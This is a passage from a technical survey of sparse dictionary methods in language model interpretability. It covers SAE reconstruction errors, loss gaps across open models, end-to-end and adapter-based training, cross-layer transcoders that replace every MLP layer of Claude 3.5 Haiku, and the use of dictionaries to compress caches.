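A dictionary for one layer might also miss a feature that the model is still assembling. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report on an AI Safety Camp project, examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb form in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate…". When the researchers removed the SAE errors from the residual stream, the part of the model under study failed completely. Restoring a small group of latents in later middle layers repaired all the damage. The error at layer 17 also strongly influenced a latent for plural subjects at layer 18.

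The errors may therefore carry partly computed features that become ordinary latents a layer or two later. This would be a limit of single-layer dictionaries, and a dictionary that spans several layers might capture these features. The evidence is preliminary. The researchers did not manage to train a multi-layer dictionary to test this, and their search for other kinds of features in the errors was inconclusive.

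#### Dense features

Some directions carry information on a large share of tokens, which conflicts with the requirement that few latents be active. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had suspected that such latents were a training fault. To test this, Sun and colleagues deleted the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the last layer's activations and trained a new SAE on the result. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

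Many of these latents have identifiable functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others promote words with a particular first letter. One pair in the last layer affects how confident the model's predictions are. Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent a single line.

Only a few latents can be active on each token, so a dense latent leaves less room for others wherever it fires. This is a problem for dictionaries that must be sparse everywhere, but a dense feature is still a direction, so a sparse dictionary could be combined with a linear side channel that represents a few dense directions. Because dense features are directions, they also explain the persistent linear error better than the nonlinear error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that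 when all the variance lies along one line, infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. We can therefore learn little about the latents even from good reconstruction of such directions.

#### Features with more than one dimension

A feature such as the day of the week may lie on a circle. Four latents in two opposite pairs can reproduce every point of a circle exactly, usually with two of them active. But an L1 penalty is up to 1.41 times as large for two perpendicular latents as for one that points straight at the target. Training may therefore produce many latents that each cover a short arc of the circle. If only one is active at a time, 8 evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. Each further latent reduces the error slightly, so a common circular feature can use up latents that could have represented rare features.

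Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how much this could matter. (A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a feature's values lie.) They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. Minimising the total loss $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$ for a fixed number of latents $N$ gives

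$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, this falls so quickly that the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents, however large the dictionary is. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many latents would cover 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold among otherwise simple features was enough to limit a dictionary of 100 million latents to finding 3 million features.

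Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model, so we don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. Encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs stopped adding latents to an artificial manifold early when its points varied in their distance from the origin. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested TopK SAEs on mixtures of circles, spheres and other known shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes' subspaces best at an intermediate sparsity, and the shapes could still be recovered afterwards at other settings. Manifolds would thus make widening a dictionary inefficient without setting a fixed minimum error. Designs that give a whole group of latents to one feature might avoid this inefficiency.

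#### Curvature

Curved surfaces come closer to a real limit of sparse linear dictionaries. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that the combinations of any $k$ latents lie in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. A curved surface bends away from its best flat approximation by an amount proportional to its curvature times the squared distance from the point of contact. If the surface has many dimensions, $k$ latents also cover only a small share of the directions in which it extends. Widening the dictionary reduced the error most slowly in the layers with the most curvature and the most dimensions. This is a correlation, so something else about these layers could be the cause.

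More latents can still reduce the error from curvature, but perhaps too slowly to notice. In a rough calculation, $M$ latents spread over a $D$-dimensional surface are separated by distances proportional to $M^{-1/D}$. The deviation grows with the square of the distance, so the squared error is proportional to $M^{-4/D}$. For $D = 100$, going from 16,000 latents to a million would remove only 15% of this error, which could easily look constant on a plot with few data points.

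#### Noise

The simplest explanation for the nonlinear error is that part of each activation is noise with no structure. Sixty directions can't reproduce noise spread over thousands of dimensions, and a wider dictionary would help very little. This would be a true limit of sparse dictionaries, but a harmless one if the noise didn't affect the language model's output. However, putting the nonlinear error back reduced the loss gap roughly in proportion to the error's size. At least some of the error therefore carries information that the model uses, unless the model performs worse merely because activations without noise are unlike those it was trained on.

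## Open models: how much of the gap better training removes

Nearly all the SAEs discussed so far were trained to minimise squared error on activations. On open models, researchers have since cut the loss gap by a fifth to a half, either by also training the SAE on the language model's predictions or by adapting the language model to a finished SAE. There is much less evidence that these methods improve the latents.

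### One direction can hide most of the error

Some language models produce massive activations, values in a few coordinates that are far larger than all the rest. They occur on a small share of tokens, often the first in a passage, and later layers attend heavily to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan examined a middle layer in each of ten open models. A single direction accounted for about 70 to 99.9% of the variance in that layer, so an SAE could get an excellent FVU just by reproducing that direction.

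Let $v$ be a unit vector along the dominant direction and $w$ its share of the variance. The part of the error along $v$ is perpendicular to the rest of the error, so their squared lengths add up. The total FVU is therefore a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{v} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\text{FVU}_{v}$ is the unexplained share of the variance along $v$, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share in all other directions. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the squared error lay along $v$. Dropping the first term gives

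$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

So the total understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$. The measured factors matched this formula to within 0.2%.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the variance. An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would explain 99.89%. In the other directions, the SAE's FVU is 0.33, so it misses a third of the variance there.

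The dominant direction probably has little effect on most of the FVU figures in earlier sections. For Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside that direction was typically only 2 to 5% higher than the total. OpenAI scaled activations to equal length, which helps explain the small difference for GPT-2, and did the same for GPT-4. But in Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total. In Qwen Scope, a suite for Qwen models, it was 99 times the total, but only about 1.03 times after leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations.

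### Loss gaps on nine models

An SAE also wastes latents on the dominant direction. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along it. Delisle and Tan avoided this with a bypass:

1. Find the dominant direction from a sample of activations.
2. Subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left.
3. When splicing, add the original component back to the SAE's output.

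The bypass is a side channel that carries a single direction, a minimal version of the low-rank channel that Engels and colleagues suggested. The language model needs the component along that direction, since replacing it with its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats.

The table gives the results for TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. The last column is the percentage by which the bypass reduced the loss gap.

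| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU in other directions | Loss gap | Loss gap with bypass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
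| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Total FVU predicts the loss gap across models poorly. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU but the smallest gap, while Qwen has by far the lowest total FVU but a larger gap than five of the others. The FVU in the other directions is also a poor predictor, since it is lowest for Pythia-70M, which has the second-largest gap.

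Qwen probably gained so much from the bypass because its dominant direction took up latents on ordinary tokens too. On those tokens, about 27 of its 64 active latents pointed partly along that direction, compared with 3 for GPT-2 and 1 for Pythia-1.4B. Most models have less to gain, and a bigger dictionary can help them more than the bypass does. On GPT-2, the bypass lowered the FVU in the other directions from 0.149 to 0.144 in one set of runs. Doubling the number of latents lowered it to 0.131, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it to 0.113.

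The bypass also passes one extra number per token, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. When Delisle and Tan removed one active latent to compensate, the SAEs kept 68 to 80% of the improvement in FVU on three models and 99% on Qwen. They did not repeat this check for the loss gap.

Larger dictionaries and more training data would probably shrink the gaps in the table. These dictionaries had only four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 16,384 at most. They were trained on 5 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, whereas even the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens. However, the test passages also came from WikiText and were at most 128 tokens long, so the gaps could be larger on longer or more varied text. Each gap comes from a single SAE and about 18,000 predictions, so the smallest differences may be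 noise.

### Training on the model's output

Even without a dominant direction, squared error ignores how much each direction matters to the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained SAEs on the predictions themselves. They spliced the SAE into the model during training, kept the model's weights fixed, and minimised

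$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y},\, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the spliced model, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the activation. A second version adds a penalty on differences at the later layers, so that the spliced model has to process the text in a similar way:

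$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+downstream}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the original and spliced models' activations at layer $k$, and $\beta_l$ is a weight.

On GPT-2 small, both versions had less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's loss gap at the same L0. Braun and colleagues also compared three SAEs with similar gaps:

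| Training | L0 | Live latents | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE could not match the results with more compute, since neither a wider dictionary nor twice as much data helped noticeably. But it used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, and training on the output may have partly corrected this shrinkage. The advantage of training on the output could therefore be smaller for newer designs.

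In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) compared end-to-end training with training on squared error alone, using TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. With 160 active latents, training on squared error alone did as well or slightly better.

End-to-end training is also hard to scale to a suite like Gemma Scope. Karvonen gives an example with six SAEs at a middle layer, in which the compute spent on running the language model rises up to 48-fold:

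- Each training step needs a run of the original model, a run of the spliced one and a backward pass, which together take four times as much compute as a single run.
- Ordinary training can stop the model at the SAE's layer, which saves half of each run, but end-to-end training can't.
- Six ordinary SAEs can share one set of activations, whereas end-to-end training has to run the model separately for each SAE.

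#### A short final stage

Karvonen avoided most of this cost by training on squared error first and adding the model's output only for the last 25 million tokens, 5% of the total in these experiments. McDougall and colleagues used a slightly more general form of the same objective for Gemma Scope 2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

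MSE is the SAE's squared reconstruction error, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the model's output. Karvonen's version has $\beta = 1$, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. The factor $\alpha$ is needed because the two errors are on very different scales, with ratios between 50 and 1,000 in Karvonen's runs. Training recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If we ignore the tiny $10^{-8}$, the gradient is

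$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1+\beta}\;\nabla\big(\ln \text{MSE} + \beta \ln \text{KL}\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 1% reduction in squared error counts as much as a 1% reduction in KL divergence in any model or layer.

The short stage closed 20 to 50% of the loss gap. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, in about half the time. It did worse with 20 active latents, where training had not converged. McDougall and colleagues don't compare their SAEs' loss gaps before and after this stage.

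Much of the improvement seems to come from a simple correction. Karvonen got more than half of it by changing the SAE's weights with a rank-2 update, the product of two very thin matrices. A small linear map or MLP placed after an unchanged SAE gave about 60% of the improvement. Adding one of these to an SAE that had already gone through the short stage helped very little, so they probably all correct the same error.

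The short stage leaves at least half of the gap, which fits the evidence from Gemma 2 that much of the error is nonlinear or comes from missing features. Still, if the method closed half of GPT-4's loss gap, the compute-equivalent would rise from 10% to about 31%, assuming the exponent of 0.05 used earlier. Nobody has published a test of the method on a model of that size.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

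Instead of changing the SAE, researchers can also train the rest of the model to work with its output. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They kept the SAE and each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and added a trainable correction:

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0\,x + A B\,x$$

$A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows, so the correction has few weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, it has 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Training minimises the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the original model's, so predicting the training text better does not in itself reduce the training loss.

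Chen and colleagues tested adapters with Gemma Scope SAEs on models with up to 27 billion parameters. After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. They closed a larger share in larger models, perhaps because those models started with larger gaps. The adapters had not converged, so longer training might close more of the gap. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the model's loss with the SAE inserted was already low, which suggests that adapters do little for the hardest tokens.

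They also measured how many hours each method took to reach a given cross-entropy:

| Model and target loss | TopK SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | TopK SAE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.57 | 12 | 243 | not reached |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2.73 | 9 | 96 | not reached |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2.70 | 70 | 156 | not reached |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2.67 | not reached | 213 | not reached |

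Adapters reached the target 2 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training wherever both methods reached it, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss on Llama. Karvonen's short final training stage is harder for adapters to beat because it also needs little compute. In his tests on Gemma 2 2B, it did slightly better than placing adapters in all layers and much better than placing them only in the layers after the SAE.

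Adapters have a clearer advantage when a model contains several SAEs, because the SAEs' errors compound. When Chen and colleagues inserted three SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, adapters lowered the cross-entropy from 3.55 to 2.45. With seven SAEs, adapters lowered it from 7.83 to 2.78. The adapted model with three SAEs had a lower cross-entropy than the unadapted model with one.

The drawback is that the SAE is now attached to a different model. With a TopK SAE, adapters in earlier layers can change which latents fire, so an explanation written for the original model may no longer be accurate. This is a serious problem for understanding the original model, but not necessarily for building a more efficient one.

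### Whether a lower loss gap means better latents

Training an SAE on the model's output can lower the loss gap without making the latents a better description of the model. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two coordinates on most text. If the activation is $(3, 1)$ and the SAE outputs $(0, 4)$, the prediction is the same even though the squared error is 18. The latents would then misrepresent the activation, and the prediction would be wrong on any text where a later layer used one coordinate alone.

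Braun and colleagues found signs of this. Their purely end-to-end SAE had almost the same loss gap as the ordinary one, but the spliced model's activations differed much more from the original's at every later layer. Its latents also varied more with the random seed. Adding the penalty on later layers brought the activations there close to those of the ordinary SAE and kept most of the gain in sparsity. In automated tests, the resulting latents were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones. The SAE trained with the penalty is therefore better evidence than the purely end-to-end one that ordinary training wastes latents on directions the model hardly uses.

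Braun and colleagues also answer the more general worry that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They argue that explanations that account for more of the model's performance are preferable. This is reasonable for comparing SAEs that work in a similar way, but the two-coordinate example shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee equally accurate explanations.

#### Benchmark results

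SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes one test of whether single latents match known concepts and another of whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others. Two more tests delete latents, either to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier or to disable a classifier for a chosen concept. According to Delisle and Tan, the benchmark's developers found that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity did not reliably improve scores on tests like these.

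Karvonen got mixed results after 15 million tokens of the short final stage on Gemma 2 2B. ReLU SAEs became better at matching concepts and separating facts but worse at both deletion tests. TopK SAEs changed less and roughly in the opposite direction, with deletion scores improving while they became worse at separating facts.

SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored clearly lower on several of the tests, at a similar loss. Karvonen suspects the cause is that end-to-end training has to process tokens in order instead of shuffling them. But the SAEs trained on squared error in this comparison saw the same unshuffled text, so token order can't fully explain the difference unless end-to-end training is more sensitive to it.

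Chen and colleagues report better SAEBench scores with adapters, and better results on general-knowledge tests run with the SAE in place. The general-knowledge results show that the spliced model works better, but they provide little evidence about the individual latents.

The bypass cut Qwen's loss gap by 44%, but it barely changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on the latents. Delisle and Tan trained these classifiers on 20 latents at a time to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. On Qwen, the bypass raised average accuracy by 0.38 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The change was less than one point on each of the eight models tested.

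The bypass did make the most important latents much more reproducible. On Qwen, only 6% of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the loss had a close match in another training run, and the bypass raised this to 99.5%. But reproducibility can improve without better reconstruction. Delisle and Tan reached 95% with the original SAE by leaving latents that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking, which doesn't change the loss gap. In GPT-2, a small penalty on the size of activations raised the share from 6% to 95% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

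These benchmarks may be unreliable. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Chanin that found noise in several benchmark scores and cases where the scores failed to track whether an SAE had found the true features. McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Karvonen adds that the tests favour clean, separate concepts, whereas the model's representations may be more entangled. If so, an end-to-end SAE could describe the model more accurately and still get a lower score.

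## Claude 3.5 Haiku: replacing every MLP layer at once

Almost every loss gap so far came from a dictionary at a single layer, which adds computation. To reduce computation, dictionaries would have to replace many layers, and each layer would then receive the errors of all the earlier ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries to replace every MLP layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller production models at the time, and of an 18-layer research model called 18L. With the largest dictionary in place, 18L's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test tokens.

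An SAE on an MLP's output cannot replace the MLP, because it needs that output as its input. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the MLP no longer has to run.

### How errors add up

A transcoder's error stays in the residual stream, which feeds every later layer. The next transcoder therefore gets inputs unlike those it was trained on, which can make its own error larger.

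Here is an invented example. Suppose that each transcoder adds a squared error equal to 1% of the stream's variance, and that errors from different layers are unrelated, so that their squares add up. Suppose also that each layer multiplies the squared error already present by a factor $g$. After $L$ layers, the total is

$$E_L = 0.01 \times \left(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{L-1}\right)$$

| Factor $g$ | Error after 10 layers | Error after 40 layers |
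|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (layers dampen errors) | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 1.00 (layers pass errors on) | 10% | 40% |
| 1.05 (layers amplify errors) | 12.6% | 121% |

In the last row, the error is larger than the signal. Each transcoder adds the same amount of error in all three rows, so a good score at every layer doesn't guarantee a working model.

Real models show some evidence of amplification. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B from three to seven, without adapters, the cross-entropy rose from 3.55 to 7.83, or more than 1 nat per added SAE. The first three SAEs must have added less than that on average, because otherwise the original model's cross-entropy would have been implausibly low, at about 0.3. The choice of layers may explain part of the difference.

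### One dictionary for all layers

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the design that Gemma Scope 2 later included, in which each latent writes to its own layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the MLP's output there, the latents and the prediction are

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^{k}$$

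Training fits all layers together by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, f_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder directions of latent $i$ into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs little more than a moderately active one. This reduces the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

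The table describes the largest dictionary for each model. The smallest had 300,000 latents in both cases.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0, all layers together | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. On average, only about five latents per layer are active on a token, but a late layer can also use the active latents of all earlier layers.

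Ameisen and colleagues build the replacement model by keeping the attention layers and replacing each MLP output with the CLT's prediction. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model its inputs also contain its own errors from earlier layers.

The 50% agreement is for 18L, although the paper's introduction gives the figure without naming the model. Ameisen and colleagues report no such figure for Haiku. The test used only tokens the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the original scores 100% by construction, and the replacement model gets half of the tokens wrong. Agreement would probably be higher on the easy tokens the test left out, and lower on tokens where the original was wrong. A loss gap over ordinary text would have been easier to compare with the single-layer results.

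### An exact match on one prompt

For explaining a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch altogether. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors (the numbers by which it rescales the stream before each sublayer) and its MLP outputs. The *local* replacement model reuses the recorded patterns and factors, and adds a fixed error term to the CLT's output at every layer and token:

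$$\hat{y}^{\ell} + \left(y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\right) = y^{\ell}$$

Its output now matches the original model's exactly, but this is not evidence that the dictionary is good. The match would be exact even if the CLT's latents never fired, because the error terms would then supply the entire MLP output.

Replacing every MLP layer lets researchers trace the causes of an output. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. In one example, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph leads from the word "Digital" to latents for saying a D, and then to latents for saying "DAG". Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

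Error terms appear in these graphs as inputs with no cause shown, and sometimes they dominate. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request, which it refused.

The local replacement model can't use less compute than the original model, because its error terms can be calculated only after the original has processed the prompt. It needs a full run of the original plus a run of the CLT. The values recorded from the original apply only to that prompt, so the original has to run again for each new token.

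Even as an explanation of the original model, the local model is accurate only near the recorded activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local model doesn't recompute its normalisation factors, so nothing rescales a change that grows too large.

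A CLT can also produce the right output without following the same steps as the original model. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports that, in a toy model built from Boolean logic, CLTs can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties encourage this. This is a serious fault in an explanation of the model, but it would matter in a substitute model only if the shortcut failed on new text.

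### Why a cross-layer transcoder does better

The usual alternative to a CLT is a separate transcoder for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the CLT's replacement model agreed with 18L more often than the per-layer transcoders' did. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the attribution graphs on two scores. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from latents or tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error terms. The scores in the table come from graphs for one example prompt, and the path length comes from graphs for another.

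| Dictionaries of 10 million latents | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the CLT is hardly better at any single step. The difference in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. If a share $c$ of the input at each step is free of error terms, a path of $n$ steps avoids them with a share of roughly $c^n$:

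$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These values are close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37, though the agreement may be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths because a model often strengthens the same information over successive layers, and each layer's transcoder must detect it again. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the CLT replaced with latents at the first layer.

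### The cost of training and running it

Despite their extra decoder weights, CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better for the same training cost, because they need fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost for two open models:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 |
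| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 |

This is between 1 and 2% of the compute used to train each language model. For Gemma 2 9B, it is also about a tenth of the compute used for the whole first Gemma Scope suite.

Running the result would be the larger problem. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a stream of 3,584 dimensions, so each latent has one encoder direction and, on average, 21.5 decoder directions. The CLT in the estimate would have

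$$5 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}584 \times (1 + 21.5) \approx 4.0 \times 10^{11} \text{ weights}$$

or more than 40 times as many as the language model. Most of the decoder could stay idle, because few latents are active on any token. But the encoder has to check every latent, which takes about 18 billion weights per token, twice as many as all of Gemma 2 9B. This replacement model would therefore need more computation than the original even if the decoder cost nothing.

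Ameisen and colleagues suggest that latents could share one linear map between each pair of layers instead of each latent having its own directions. By the same arithmetic, this would shrink the decoder from about 385 billion weights to about 29 billion. They have not tested the idea, and it would not shrink the encoder.

### Gemma 3 and other models

CLTs for open models now exist, but their effect on the loss is poorly documented. The CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models have about 256,000 or 512,000 latents, with targets of 50 or 150 active latents. McDougall and colleagues evaluated them by FVU and attribution graph size, and discussed loss gaps only for single-layer SAEs. Some of the CLTs have a skip connection, a linear map from each MLP's input to its predicted output, which computes the linear part of the MLP's output without using latents. The skip connection lowered the FVU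 at the same L0. On an acronym prompt, CLTs also needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the loss after replacing every MLP in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They compared both kinds of transcoder with their own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and learns which pieces each token needs. Their method also covers the attention matrices. At the same sparsity, it added less loss than transcoders trained in the usual way. It no longer had a clear lead when the transcoders were also trained on the model's output, but those transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training objective.

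The decomposition of the whole model gave these results:

| Pieces in use | Cross-entropy | Loss gap | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

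The fourth row is the sparse case, which uses an average of 205 of roughly 10,000 live pieces per token. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that 8 to 27% compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, where OpenAI replaced only one layer. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute. They also read the compute-equivalent off the small model's training curve. If its learning rate was still high at that point, a shorter run ending there could have reached a lower loss, and the true compute-equivalent would be lower.

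Better reconstruction of each layer may not be the best way to improve a replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) worked on Gemma 3 4B without a learned dictionary, keeping only the most active of the MLP's own neurons and passing the result through one trained linear map. This model's predictions were closer to the original's, by KL divergence, than those of a model with transcoders, even though its FVU was much higher. Part of the advantage may come from training the map on the model's predictions, since Karvonen found that a small linear map trained this way also improved ordinary SAEs. The method saves little computation as it stands, because finding the most active neurons requires computing all of them.

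Accumulated error is visible in image models. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, without error terms. The generated images kept their composition, object placement and style, but small objects, textures and sharp edges changed.

Errors should also be smaller if the dictionary has less to predict. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses this approach for a reasoning model and the base model it came from. At each layer, a transcoder supplies only the difference between the two models' MLPs, so the base model's MLP still has to run.

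## Sparse dictionaries used to compress caches, weights and embeddings

A dictionary can also save resources without replacing any of a model's layers, because storing a vector as a few dictionary entries takes less memory than storing all its numbers. Researchers have used this to shrink the attention cache that a language model builds as it generates text, the model's weights, and the embeddings that search systems compare. The dictionary's entries don't need to be interpretable for these uses, so the methods can be judged by how much they save and how much accuracy they lose.

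### Storing the attention cache

For each new token, attention compares a query vector with a key vector for every earlier token, and uses the results to weight the earlier tokens' value vectors. Models keep the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 pairs of keys and values each, and every vector has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. One token therefore takes up

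$$32 \times 8 \times 2 \times 256 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

A text of 128,000 tokens fills about 17 GB, roughly as much as the model's weights.

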